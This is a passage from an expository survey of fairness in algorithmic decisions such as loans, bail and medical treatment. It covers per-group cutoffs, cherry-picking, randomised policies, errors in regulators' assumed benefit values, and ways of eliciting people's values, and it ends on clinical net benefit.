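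The decision maker has its own utility matrix with values u_dy. The first aim is high utility for the decision maker, measured as the average of these values over all applicants. The second aim is a good fairness score, calculated from the groups' average benefits. This score is either the benefit gap, which should be small, or the average benefit of the worse-off group, which should be large.

The bank has no reason to use a rule if another rule earns it more and is at least as fair. The rules that remain after the bank discards all such rules form the Pareto frontier, where the bank can gain utility only by giving up fairness.

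Infinitely many rules are possible, including ones that approve people by coin toss or only in certain bands of p. Wilms and Heitz prove that every rule on the frontier uses a single cutoff for each group.

### Why one cutoff per group is enough

Let f(p) be what the decision maker gains by approving someone instead of refusing them, and b(p) what the applicant gains:

- f(p) = p × (u_11 - u_01) + (1 - p) × (u_10 - u_00)
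- b(p) = p × (w_11 - w_01) + (1 - p) × (w_10 - w_00)

Both are straight lines when plotted against p. The first is negative at p = 0 and positive at p = 1, because the decision maker wants to approve people who will succeed and refuse those who won't.

Now suppose the bank wants as much utility as possible from one group while keeping that group's average benefit at a fixed level. The standard method is to put a price λ on benefit and approve everyone for whom:

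f(p) + λ × b(p) > 0

The price is positive if the bank has to raise the group's benefit and negative if the bank has to lower it. The sum of two straight lines is also a straight line, so it crosses zero at most once. The bank should approve everyone above the crossing point if the line rises (a lower-bound cutoff) and everyone below it if the line falls (an upper-bound cutoff).

The fairness score depends only on the groups' averages. If the bank replaces one group's rule with a more profitable one that has the same average benefit, fairness stays the same and utility rises. A rule on the frontier therefore has to use the best cutoff in every group. (Wilms and Heitz reach this result differently, by showing that the bank can improve any other rule by shifting approvals between two values of p.)

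The result covers equality, maximin and the other principles of distribution, as well as partial fairness. It assumes that the bank knows p, may treat the groups differently and uses a single fairness score, so it does not cover equalised odds. It also assumes that benefit values are the same for everyone in a group, though they may differ between groups. If a default hurts people without savings more than others in their group, p no longer determines who gains most from a loan.

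Demographic parity never requires an upper-bound cutoff, because b(p) is the same for everyone and so the sum always rises with p. One may be needed when approval helps people who succeed and harms people who fail. Both lines then rise with p, so their sum can fall only if λ is negative. An upper-bound cutoff is therefore a way to lower a group's benefit. Under maximin, a decision maker never has a reason to do that, because it cannot improve the score.

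### The cheapest way to close a gap

In the main example of Wilms and Heitz, the decision maker's utility is 1 for a success, -0.5 for a failure and 0 for a refusal. The decision subjects' values are +1, -1 and 0, as in the bank example. The expected utility is therefore f(p) = 1.5p - 0.5 for the decision maker and b(p) = 2p - 1 for the subject. On average, the bank gains from lending to anyone with p above one third, but borrowers gain only if p is above one half. Between these points, the bank profits from loans that harm the borrower on average.

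The groups are equally large. The average p is 0.625 in one, here called group A, and 0.45 in the other, group B. Group A benefits more, so the bank can narrow the gap by lowering A's benefit or raising B's. Some ways of doing this are much cheaper than others:

| Change | Cost to the bank | Benefit shifted | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve someone in A with p = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
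| Refuse someone in B with p = 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Refuse someone in A with p = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refuse someone in A with p = 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

To narrow the gap in benefit between the groups, the bank first lends to people in A who will probably default and refuses people in B whom a loan would probably harm. Once it has approved everyone in A, the cheapest way left to lower that group's benefit is to refuse its safest borrowers. Wilms and Heitz find that the bank starts doing this when the gap has to fall below about 0.18.

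With the paper's distributions of p, the results are:

| Aim | Approved in A | Approved in B | Average benefit, A | Average benefit, B | Bank's utility, as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's utility only | p ≥ 0.33 | p ≥ 0.33 | 0.271 | 0.015 | 100% |
| Gap of about 0.18 | Everyone | p ≥ 0.43 | 0.250 | 0.067 | 97% |
| No gap | p ≤ 0.73 | p ≥ 0.44 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 64% |
| Maximin | p ≥ 0.33 | p ≥ 0.50 | 0.271 | 0.079 | 92% |

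The bank loses little from the first reduction in the gap because approving or rejecting the people involved barely changes its utility. This reduction also helps group B a lot, even though the bank approves only 54% of the group instead of 77%. Closing the rest of the gap takes away a third of the bank's maximum utility and most of group A's benefit, while raising group B's average benefit by just 0.003.

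Group B benefits more under maximin than under equality, group A loses nothing, and the bank loses much less utility. If the bank instead used a cutoff of 0.5 for both groups, each group would get the highest average benefit any rule could give it, and the bank would keep 88% of its maximum utility.

The conflict in this example arises because the bank wants to make loans that harm borrowers. If the bank's own break-even probability were above one half, the cheapest way to narrow the gap would be to refuse the least safe of its approved borrowers in group A. The bank could then close the gap completely without an upper-bound cutoff.

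### Preferring the people least likely to succeed

Under the rule that closes the gap, the bank refuses an applicant in group A with a p of 0.9 and approves another with a p of 0.1. Swapping the two would add 1.2 to the bank's total utility and 1.6 to the group's total benefit. The only reason not to swap them is that doing so would widen the gap.

Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, call it cherry-picking when a classifier approves someone and refuses a person in the same group with a higher p. In their example, a university must have the same graduation rate for the men and women it admits. Suppose 60% of the admitted men graduate, and 80% of the admitted women (24 of 30). If the next women on the list have a 50% chance of graduating, the university could lower the women's rate to 60% by admitting 60 more of them, of whom 30 would graduate. Or it could admit 10 women who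 are certain to drop out. An overworked university that doesn't care about women's education would prefer the second option.

This is unfair to the better candidates the university rejects. Favier and Calders point out that it may also reinforce prejudice, because colleagues or teachers who believe a group is less able will see its selected members fail.

Cherry-picking can result from honest optimisation as well as from trickery. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) prove this for predictive parity in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. Suppose a bank wants a certain share of approved borrowers to repay in each group. If this target is below a group's overall repayment rate, the bank can approve the most people by refusing only the safest applicants.

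In one simulation, a bank earns 7 from each repaid loan and loses 3 on each default. About 40% of one group would repay and 60% of the other. Predictive parity requires the same share of approved applicants to repay in each group. If the groups are equally large, the best rule under this constraint approves applicants whose probability of repaying, p, is at least 0.44 in the first group and 0.08 in the second. If the second group is only a tenth as large as the first, the bank does better by lowering the shared repayment rate to 56% and refusing everyone in the second group with p above 0.84, about an eighth of that group.

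The same paper shows that predictive parity can also harm the group it seems meant to protect. Using COMPAS data, it considers a judge for whom releasing someone who reoffends is ten times as bad as detaining someone who would not have reoffended. With no fairness condition, the judge detains everyone whose estimated risk is above 0.15. Under predictive parity, the cutoff rises to 0.27 for white defendants and falls to 0.05 for all others, so the judge detains almost all non-white defendants.

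Favier and Calders show that demographic parity and equal opportunity always allow a best solution without cherry-picking, however one measures the classifier's performance. This guarantee fails for fairness measures that improve both when more people who would succeed are approved and when fewer people who would fail are approved. For almost any such measure, they prove that there is some combination of groups and performance measure for which every best solution involves cherry-picking. Average benefit is a measure of this kind whenever approval helps repayers and harms defaulters.

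They don't claim that cherry-picking is always necessary, and it is an open question how often it occurs in practice. They expect it to be fairly common, since their proof relies on a minority for which the classifier works less well, and data about marginalised groups are often poorer.

They advise training a classifier to estimate p as well as possible, without any fairness aim, and dealing with fairness afterwards. This makes the decisions easier to inspect, but it doesn't prevent cherry-picking. The bank in Wilms and Heitz's example knows p exactly, sets its cutoffs afterwards and still does best by refusing its safest applicants.

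A regulator could ban upper-bound cutoffs. In the example, the bank would then have to close the gap by approving people in group A only if their p is at least 0.84, which is about 9% of the group. It would keep 40% of its maximum utility instead of 64%, and group A's average benefit would still be only about 0.07. The ban ensures that the bank never rejects a safer applicant while approving a riskier one in the same group, but it doesn't stop levelling down. Allowing a moderate gap or switching to maximin would address both problems.

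### Equality and maximin on five datasets

Gupta and colleagues compare how much the decision maker loses under equality and under maximin on five datasets. Two simulate lending and hiring. The others are the 1,000 German credit records, 98,859 loan applications to the lender Home Credit and the records of 4,559 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They recommend that everyone involved look at the whole frontier before choosing a rule, because a fairness requirement fixed in advance may cause the decision maker a very large loss.

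In the German credit data, a lender with separate rules for men and women could keep about 98% of its maximum utility under maximin but less than 75% under exact equality. With a single rule for both groups, it could not get close to equality without a large loss of utility.

Maximin costs the lender little here partly because of the values chosen. The applicants' values come from the lending example of Hertweck and colleagues (+10 for a repaid loan, -5 for a default, -1 for refusing a would-be repayer), so a loan benefits anyone with a repayment probability p above 0.31. The lender earns interest on a repaid loan but loses only 1% of the amount in a default. If a two-year loan earned 5% a year, the lender would expect to profit from anyone with p above 0.09. Such a lender wants to approve nearly everyone, and refusing a few very risky applicants for their own good costs it little. If a default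 cost half the loan, the lender would need p above 0.83 and would have to give up far more profit to serve the worse-off group well.

The values for the sepsis data are even harder to accept. The decision is whether to put a patient on a ventilator, and survival is worth 100 to the patient either way. Dying counts as -40 with ventilation and -20 without. Since the analysis also assumes that the decision does not affect survival, ventilation can never help a patient, and the best policy for patients would be to ventilate nobody. Gupta and colleagues say their values are illustrations and their theory does not depend on the exact numbers, but the percentages they report do depend on them.

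### Why accurate policies can serve both sides badly

Gupta and colleagues also looked for policies that best combined accuracy and equal opportunity on the German credit data, then judged them by the utilities of the lender and the applicants. These policies covered only a small part of the range of possible compromises between lender and applicants, and other policies often offered better compromises.

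For an applicant with a p of 0.4, refusal is the most accurate decision, because the applicant has a 60% chance of defaulting. But with the values above, a loan is better for both sides on average. The applicant gains 1.4 units compared with a refusal, and the lender earns about 3.4% of the amount.

Accuracy gives equal weight to approving an applicant who defaults and rejecting one who would have repaid, but neither the lender nor the applicant weighs these errors equally. Equal opportunity doesn't correct this because it leaves out applicants who would default. A policy can therefore be the best available by both measures even if another policy would make the lender and both groups better off.

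### Do randomised decisions help?

Gupta and colleagues report that lenders and hospitals can often do better by leaving some decisions to chance. In their randomised policies, the chance of approval rises smoothly with p instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a cutoff. They measure how good a set of policies is by the share of the area between the worst and best corners of the graph that its frontier covers. With equality as the fairness aim, the results on the training data were:

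| Dataset | Same rule for all, cutoffs | Same rule for all, randomised | Separate rules, cutoffs | Separate rules, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated credit | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Simulated hiring | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| German credit | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Home Credit | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Sepsis | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The apparent conflict with Wilms and Heitz, who prove that the best rules involve no chance, arises because the two papers allow different rules. Wilms and Heitz let each group have its own cutoff, which can be a lower or an upper bound. Gupta and colleagues compare their randomised policies only with lower-bound cutoffs, and in half of the comparisons both groups must have the same cutoff.

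The largest gains come from the shared rules. The proof that one cutoff per group is enough doesn't apply to them, because the bank can't weight each group's benefit differently. The best decision at a given p then depends on how many of the applicants with that p belong to each group, so a single cutoff may be a poor rule, and randomising makes it more flexible.

Even here, the bank doesn't strictly need to randomize. If p varies continuously, the bank can approve every second narrow band of p and get almost the same averages as by tossing a coin for each applicant. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz proved a general version of this result in 1951, and Favier and Calders draw on the same branch of mathematics. Approving alternate bands would be absurd in practice, because approval would depend on meaningless differences in p, whereas a lottery openly gives similar applicants similar chances.

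When each group has its own rule, randomising may help only because upper-bound cutoffs are unavailable. In Wilms and Heitz's example, closing the gap with lower-bound cutoffs leaves the bank with 40% of its maximum utility. Giving everyone in group A the same 29% chance of a loan leaves it with 47%, and no rule is more profitable if a higher p must never reduce a person's chances. An upper-bound cutoff, which breaks that condition, leaves the bank with 64%.

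Two other results fit this explanation. Under maximin, which never requires an upper-bound cutoff, randomising improved the score on the training data by at most 0.02. When Gupta and colleagues varied the decision maker's values on the simulated credit data, they found no gain from randomising unless the decision maker gained more from a success than it lost from a failure. A lender that loses at least as much from a failure as it gains from a success can equalise benefits without an upper-bound cutoff.

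The explanation is probably incomplete, though. In the German credit study, the lender's profit also depends on the size and length of the loan, so a cutoff on p alone may not be the best rule. The classifier was right about 98% of the training records but only 72% of new ones, so its estimates of p were unreliable. The search also tried ten times as many settings per group for the randomised policies. Gupta and colleagues did not test upper-bound cutoffs, so it is unclear how much of the gain from separate randomised rules would remain if those cutoffs were included.

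A lottery also counts as cherry-picking under Favier and Calders's definition, since a riskier applicant will sometimes win when a safer one loses. However, the safer applicant always has at least as good a chance as the riskier one, which is not true under an upper-bound cutoff. Gupta and colleagues don't recommend randomising everywhere, and they note that a decision maker would have to explain and justify it. In one of their policies for the German credit data, the lender randomises mainly for one group and uses an almost fixed cutoff for the other, which may be especially hard to justify to the first group.

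### Are separate cutoffs legal?

Wilms and Heitz note that a court in a discrimination case may ask whether the decision maker could have reached its goals with less inequality. The frontier could help answer this question. An auditor can estimate it from the distribution of p in each group, then check how far the bank's current rule is from it. But the frontier assumes a separate cutoff for each group. If separate cutoffs are illegal, a better point on the frontier doesn't prove that the bank had a lawful alternative.

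In US employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, prohibits different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also allows applicants to challenge a neutral practice with unequal effects if the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that serves its needs. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such disparate-impact cases low priority, but it did not change the statute. In the EU, the Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits less favourable treatment because of racial or ethnic origin, but lets member states keep measures that compensate for disadvantages. A neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, which is hard to show if a less harmful rule would work as well. An experiment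 by Wilms and Heitz suggests that neutral rules and separate treatment can be hard to distinguish. On the Adult census records, an existing algorithm with no access to group membership still came close to applying a different cutoff to each group, presumably by using features correlated with membership. They ask whether the law should treat such a classifier as direct or indirect discrimination, and leave the question open.

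## Who can say what a decision is worth, and what if they are wrong?

The methods described so far take the benefit values as given. In practice a regulator has to assume these values, because only borrowers know how much a loan would help them. Ben-Porat and colleagues find that when a regulator makes a bank equalise benefits using values that differ from the real ones, the worse-off group can end up with even less.

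### A rule that harms the group it should protect

In the model, loan applicants get some benefit from a loan and none from a refusal. The bank knows each applicant's probability of repaying and cares only about profit. The regulator can't observe the real benefits, so it assumes values for them and orders the bank to give both groups the same average benefit according to those values. The bank then picks the most profitable lending rule that complies.

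In their example, the bank earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it wants to lend to anyone whose probability of repaying is above two thirds. Each group contains three equally common types of borrower. The paper gives only proportions, but suppose there are 28 people of each type, or 84 per group:

| Probability of repaying | First type | Second type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
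| Group A | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Group B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without a fairness rule, the bank lends to 56 people in group A and 28 in group B. Suppose every loan is really worth 1 to the borrower, whether or not they repay it. The average benefit is then 2/3 in group A and 1/3 in group B.

The regulator, however, assumes that a loan benefits only people who repay it, and imposes equal opportunity. By this measure group B looks better off, because the bank lends to all 28 repayers in group B but to only 42 of the 49 (six sevenths) in group A. The bank could close the gap by lending to the third type in group A, but that would bring 7 repaid loans and 21 defaults, at a net cost of 35. It instead refuses 4 of the 28 repayers in group B, because that costs only 4. Group B's real average falls from 1/3 to 2/7.

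The example doesn't depend on valuing a default as highly as a repaid loan, which may seem odd. Group B is still worse off than group A as long as a default harms the borrower less than a repaid loan benefits them. The four people who lose their loans would all have repaid.

Knowing the right values would not have helped group B much either. A regulator who knew that every loan was worth 1 would have imposed demographic parity. The bank's cheapest response would have been to refuse half of its borrowers in group A, who bring in little profit, rather than lend to people in group B who were certain to default. Group A's approval rate would have fallen to 1/3, the rate group B already had.

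### When the rule still helps

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the constraint can't harm the worse-off group if the same group is worse off under the bank's original rule by both the assumed and the real values. If the assumed values make the wrong group look worse off, the constraint can't help the group that really is worse off and may harm it.

The proof starts with the highest profit the bank can make from one group at each level of assumed benefit. This profit has a single peak, at the level the bank would choose without a constraint. The constraint forces both groups to the same level. The bank won't choose a level below both peaks or above both, because moving it toward the peaks would increase profit from both groups. The common level therefore lies between the peaks, so the assumed benefit rises for the group that looked worse off.

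The second step uses the weight λ that the bank gives to benefit, as in the previous section. In the group whose assumed benefit has to rise, λ is zero or positive, so a higher assumed benefit never counts against an applicant. If no loan has a negative assumed benefit, the bank still approves everyone it approved before and may add borrowers. If those extra loans do no real harm, the group's real benefit can't fall. In the other group, the bank can only remove borrowers.

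The requirement that loans do no harm is essential. Ben-Porat and colleagues defend it by arguing that nobody would apply for a loan they expected to hurt them. The earlier example of falling credit scores is a counterexample to their further claim that allowing negative expected benefits doesn't change their results. A regulator who imposes demographic parity values every loan at 1. Group B is behind whether benefits are measured by this value or by the real changes in credit scores. Yet when group B made up a tenth of the applicants, demographic parity turned the group's average gain of 10.5 points into a loss of 3.0.

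A regulator can sometimes be sure which group benefits more on average without knowing the exact value of each decision. Suppose each assumed value is within a factor α of the real one. If one group's assumed average is more than α² times the other's, its real average must also be higher. If the values could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the assumed averages must differ by more than a factor of 4 to guarantee the ranking. This test can't be used in the example above because the regulator valued defaulted loans at 0 when they were really worth 1, and no finite α covers that error.

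### Values estimated from data

When the values come from data, such as a bank's estimates of the benefit and profit from each loan, Ben-Porat and colleagues suggest treating the estimates as correct and limiting the resulting error. They show that when the benefit and profit are known, a simple search finds the price λ that brings each group to a given level of benefit, and a second search finds the most profitable common level.

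With estimates, the bank can come within ε of the highest possible profit and of equal real benefits. If all values are scaled so that none exceeds 1, and η is the larger of the average errors in the two estimates, then:

ε = 2 × √(6 × (1 / share of A + 1 / share of B) × η)

This guarantee is weak. If the groups are equally large, limiting ε to 0.1 requires an average error of about 0.0001. An average error of 0.01 allows an ε of 0.98, which is almost the whole range of possible benefits. The formula covers the worst case, so actual results may be much better. The method also requires someone to measure the real benefits for a sample of borrowers, and measuring those benefits was the original problem.

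A regulator who distrusts all benefit values could forbid the bank to use group membership, but this can be worse. Suppose there are two equally common types of applicant. In group A, the first type repays with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, and in group B these probabilities are reversed. A bank with a cutoff of 0.6 lends to half of each group. If it can't see the group, it has to use each type's average probability, which is 1/2, so it lends to nobody.

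### How wrong can the cost of a default be?

In the first version of the bank example, both groups received the same decisions, but a default was worth -3 in group B and -1 in group A. In the second version, defaults were equally bad in both groups, but group B had fewer repayers. The table varies the value of a default in group B only, so group A's average is always 0.30.

| Value of a default in B | Average in B, first version | Average in B, second version |
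|---|---|---|
| -3 | 0.10 | -0.25 |
| -2 | 0.20 | -0.10 |
| -1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| -0.5 | 0.35 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| +0.67 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

In the first version, the groups are equally well off if a default is worth -1 to group B, and group B is better off if a default hurts it any less than that. Calling group B disadvantaged therefore depends entirely on the claim that defaults hurt its members more. In the second version, the groups are equal only if a default is worth +0.67 to group B, and group B is better off only above that. Anyone who thinks defaults are harmful must agree that group B is worse off, unless a repaid loan is also worth much more to its members (2.25 if a default is worth -1).

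A mistake in the first version can widen the gap between groups. Suppose the regulator assumes a default is worth -3, and the bank complies by refusing two thirds of the people it used to approve in group A, which lowers that group's average from 0.30 to 0.10. If a default in group B is really worth -0.5, that group's average was already slightly higher, at 0.35, and the regulator has widened the gap from 0.05 to 0.25.

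Even if the regulator is right about which group is worse off, the gap can grow. If a default is really worth -1.5, group B starts at 0.25, behind group A's 0.30. The same order leaves group B at 0.25 and lowers group A to 0.10, so the gap triples. The theorem rules out losses for the group that starts worse off, but it doesn't guarantee a smaller gap.

### Asking experts and the public

Experts can measure some effects of a decision, such as what a default costs in fees and higher interest. But Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that experts can only approximate what a loan is worth to the people who receive it, which depends on those people's private tastes and other options.

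In *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2019) asked 90 members of the public, recruited online, to each compare 25 pairs of imaginary defendants and choose who would benefit more from the risk label an algorithm had given them. The method assumes that participants score each defendant by adding up weighted features, and that the wider the gap between two scores, the more likely they are to choose the defendant with the higher one. It then finds the weights that best fit the answers.

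On average, a high-risk label had a weight of -0.43 and actually reoffending had a weight of -0.18. Race, gender, age, the type of charge and previous convictions all had weights between -0.1 and 0.1. If D = 1 is a low-risk label and Y = 1 means not reoffending, the first two weights give a utility matrix with w_11 = 0, w_10 = -0.18, w_01 = -0.43 and w_00 = -0.61.

In this matrix, a low-risk label improves everyone's position by exactly 0.43. The gain is uniform because the method uses a simple sum, which can't represent a decision that helps some people more than others. The survey's instructions suggested that a low-risk label might do more for a defendant with children, but a weight for having children would raise that defendant's score equally under either label. In lending, the method could not represent a loan that helps people who repay and harms people who default.

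The question also asked who would benefit more "from an ethical standpoint", so some participants may have judged how much a defendant's benefit should count rather than how large it was. Sen distinguished between the two.

Another 25 questions asked which defendant deserved more leniency. Yaghini and colleagues use the answers to score what each defendant deserves, and require defendants with the same score to have the same prospects of benefit. The score is a claim differentiator that the participants chose. A felony charge counted against a defendant about as much as reoffending did. Most participants had said that race and gender were morally irrelevant, but on average their answers favoured non-white and female defendants.

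Participants also disagreed in ways the averages didn't show. Younger participants thought young defendants deserved more leniency, while older participants leaned slightly the other way. About two thirds of the sample were liberal, nearly three quarters were white, and none answered as a defendant. Yaghini and colleagues present the study as a test of the method and reject the idea that the average opinion of ordinary people can settle moral dilemmas.

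### Inferring values from choices

People's choices are evidence about what they value. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 and a refusal 0, and someone who knows they have a 60% chance of repaying applies for a loan. A default can't be worse than -1.5 for them, or they would expect to lose by borrowing. If a default were worth -3, nobody with less than a 75% chance of repaying should apply. If many people in group B apply with lower chances than that, -3 may be too low. Alternatively, they may be too optimistic about repaying, or so short of alternatives that a refusal is worth much less than 0.

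A regulator could also ask people to choose between classifiers. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) uses a theorem by Harsanyi to argue that any trade-off between accuracy and fairness must take the form of a weighted sum of utilities. The regulator can then calculate the weights from a person's preferences. For example, post-processing the bank's classifier reduced the benefit gap from 0.25 to 0.10 and accuracy from 80% to 72.5%. In the simplest case, where the utilities are just the accuracy and the gap, someone who is indifferent between the original and post-processed classifiers would give up half a percentage point of accuracy to reduce the gap by 0.01.

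The paper applies the method to COMPAS but leaves collecting human judgements for future work. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) uses a survey to estimate one shared set of preferences among fairness notions, based on 75 participants who saw ten sets of ten donor-recipient pairs. Such weights show how much people care about a given measure of fairness, not what a default is worth. Someone who rejects a classifier that makes more loans might think defaults are terrible, or might object to how it divides the loans between groups.

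### Auctions for correct predictions

Surveys also give people a reason to exaggerate if their answers affect decisions. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* proposes an auction meant to prevent this where people want accurate predictions. Each person in the training data bids by stating how much a correct prediction is worth to them, and the system trains the classifier with each person's error weighted by their bid.

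The paper proves that raising a bid can turn a person's prediction from wrong to right but never from right to wrong. So if bidding is free, everyone should claim the highest possible value. All the weights are then equal, and the system produces the ordinary classifier the auction was meant to improve on.

Payments remove the reason to exaggerate. Anyone who gets a correct prediction pays the lowest bid that would have secured it, given everyone else's bids. People with wrong predictions pay nothing. Suppose the lowest sufficient bid for one person is 2:

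| Real value | Bid | Prediction | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | Correct | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 10 | Correct | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | Correct | 2 | -1 |

Since the payment doesn't rise with the bid, bidding more than a prediction is worth never helps, and it causes a loss when the bidder wins and has to pay more than the prediction is worth. Bidding less risks losing a prediction that was worth its price. An honest bid is therefore best whatever other people do.

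To find a person's payment, the system retrains the classifier with different bids for that person until it finds the bid at which their prediction changes. It can skip most people, because anyone whose prediction would be correct even with a bid of 0 pays nothing. Only people close to the classifier's boundary can owe a payment. For common linear classifiers, this zone shrinks in proportion as the training data grow, so the expected total payment stays below a fixed limit however many people take part. In an experiment with census records, at most about 20 people paid. For a classifier that copies each person's nearest neighbours, total payments can grow with the size of the data.

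The experiments on real records had to simulate what a correct prediction was worth to each person. When the simulated values depended on working hours, the method increased total benefit by up to 5% with little loss of accuracy. When they depended on the outcome, total benefit rose by up to 23% and accuracy fell by up to 21%. Real bidders may be less predictable. The paper cites evidence that people often fail to bid honestly even when they know honesty is their best strategy.

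It is also unclear why people would bid. The system requires the true outcome for everyone in the training data, and a patient who already has a firm diagnosis gains little from a classifier that predicts it correctly.

### Does willingness to pay favour the rich?

An auction favors richer people if bids are in money. Take the logarithmic measure from earlier, in which each doubling of savings adds 1 to a person's benefit. Suppose a correct diagnosis is worth 0.5 to someone with savings of 10,000 and 0.1 to someone with 100,000. The poorer person gains five times as much but would pay at most about 2,900 for it, while the richer person would pay up to about 6,700. The auction would therefore give the richer person's diagnosis more than twice the weight.

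The auction maximises total willingness to pay, which equals total benefit only if money is worth the same to everyone. The paper acknowledges that some people may be unable to afford bids that match their true values, and that whether someone has to pay may be related to their group. It suggests subsidising payments or charging people in some other way. A subsidy would have to be a fixed amount, because if the system covered whatever each person owed, people could again exaggerate their values without paying for it.

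A planner could also multiply the bids of poorer people before training, using the kind of weights that Rosenfeld and Xu want planners to choose openly. Bidding honestly would still be each person's best strategy, as long as their own bid didn't affect their multiplier. In the example, restoring the five-to-one ratio would take a multiplier of about 11, and the planner would have to know people's savings.

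Even honest bids wouldn't reveal which group is worse off, because they measure only how much better a correct prediction is than a wrong one. As the diagnosis example showed, adding a constant to one group's values can change which group is worse off without changing these differences. An auction can therefore help maximise total benefit, but it can't provide the ranking of groups that a regulator needs to avoid doing harm.

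### What people call fair

Most experiments ask people to judge the fairness of a classifier, not the value of its decisions. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) showed participants two algorithms' predictions for ten people, along with the true outcomes, and asked which algorithm was more discriminatory. Each participant answered up to 20 such questions, chosen to identify which of four criteria best matched their answers. One group of 100 participants judged predictions of crime, and another 100 judged predictions of skin cancer.

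Demographic parity matched the choices of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. The researchers had expected equal error rates to fit best for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. But demographic parity is also the easiest criterion to judge at a glance. In a smaller experiment where participants were given the calculated differences, it still matched the choices of 17 of 20 people for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer. Equal average benefit was not among the four criteria, and participants saw no benefit values, so the results don't show whether people would prefer it.

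A separate question offered three algorithms:

| | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 89% | 99% | 94% |
| Second | 90% | 92% | 91% |
| Third | 86% | 86% | 86% |

The first has the highest total, the second is best under maximin, and the third achieves equality by levelling down. Srivastava and colleagues found that participants cared more about accuracy and less about equality when a prediction concerned skin cancer rather than flu symptoms, or determined jail time rather than bail.

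People also seem to care about why groups differ. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, described cancer-detection models for two racial groups to 85 people, most of them familiar with machine learning. When separate models for the two groups were equally accurate, participants rated equal accuracy as fairer. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten percentage points, participants gave the highest average rating to a joint model that kept the difference.

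One alternative gave both groups the accuracy of the better group, which would have helped one group and harmed nobody. Participants still tended to rate it as less fair than keeping the gap, though the result was not always statistically clear. They may have doubted that such a model was possible. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the original accuracies as a reference point. The preference for keeping the gap was weaker when the group with better predictions also had more training data, which suggests that participants were less willing to accept a gap that better data might close.

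Other recent studies also found limited support for strict equality. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), participants chose among combinations of bias and inaccuracy. They significantly preferred high bias with no inaccuracy for prison, mortgage and insurance decisions. This preference is consistent with equalised odds, which a classifier that makes no mistakes satisfies automatically. Any remaining bias would have to be of another kind, such as unequal approval rates.

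In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants rated algorithms that ignored group membership about two points fairer than "affirmative" ones, which favour historically disadvantaged groups. They did not rate affirmative and discriminatory algorithms significantly differently. This could be a problem for equalising benefits, which often requires a different cutoff for each group.

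People who might be affected by a decision also choose different fairness measures from experts. *I think this is fair* (2025) asked such people to choose measures for a credit-rating system. They most often chose counterfactual fairness, under which a decision would stay the same if the person had belonged to another group. Measures they defined themselves came second and equal opportunity third. Experts often use demographic parity, partly because it is easier to apply. *EARN Fairness* (2024) had 18 people without a background in AI choose measures and then negotiate. Negotiation lets people explain their reasons, which averaging survey answers does not, but the result may depend on who takes part.

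### When people learn to want less

Even honest answers can mislead if people have adjusted their wishes to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster described such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Someone whom banks have always refused may stop minding, or stop thinking a loan would help much.

The effect on a benefit comparison depends on which value has adapted. Suppose the bank refuses 10 of the 50 would-be repayers in group A and 18 of the 50 in group B, and approves 10 would-be defaulters in each. A repaid loan is worth 1, a default is worth -1, and the true value of a wrongful refusal is -1. Group A then averages 0.20 and group B 0.04. If people in group B have stopped minding refusals and value them at 0, their average appears to be 0.22. The group the bank treats worse now looks better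 off, so a rule based on these answers could take loans away from it.

If people in group B instead underestimate how much a repaid loan would help them, the group looks even worse off than it is. A regulator who wants equal benefits would then favour group B more, while one who maximises total benefit would direct loans to people who say they value them more. Auctions have the same problem, since people who expect little benefit will bid low if they bid honestly.

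Using the same values for both groups avoids this but overrides real differences in what people want, such as a dislike of debt. A regulator could look for adaptation by asking the same people how much they value a loan before and after they gain access to credit. If their answers rise towards group A's, the earlier ones probably reflected a lack of opportunity. Comparing borrowers with non-borrowers in group B is easier but less reliable, because people who value loans more are also more likely to have applied for them.

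## What do benefit measures show in medicine and public services?

Doctors often have to decide how many healthy patients they may treat needlessly to help one who is ill. Guidelines usually set a threshold, the risk of disease above which treatment is worthwhile. A threshold of 20% implies that helping one ill patient is worth the harm of treating four healthy ones. Researchers can therefore take benefit values from guidelines, as in the cancer-drug and sepsis examples, instead of inventing them.

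### Net benefit

The standard measure is net benefit. Here, Y = 1 means that a patient has or will develop the disease, and D = 1 means that they are treated. If t is the threshold, and a model tested on N patients produces TP true positives and FP false positives, then:

net benefit = TP / N - FP / N × t / (1 - t)

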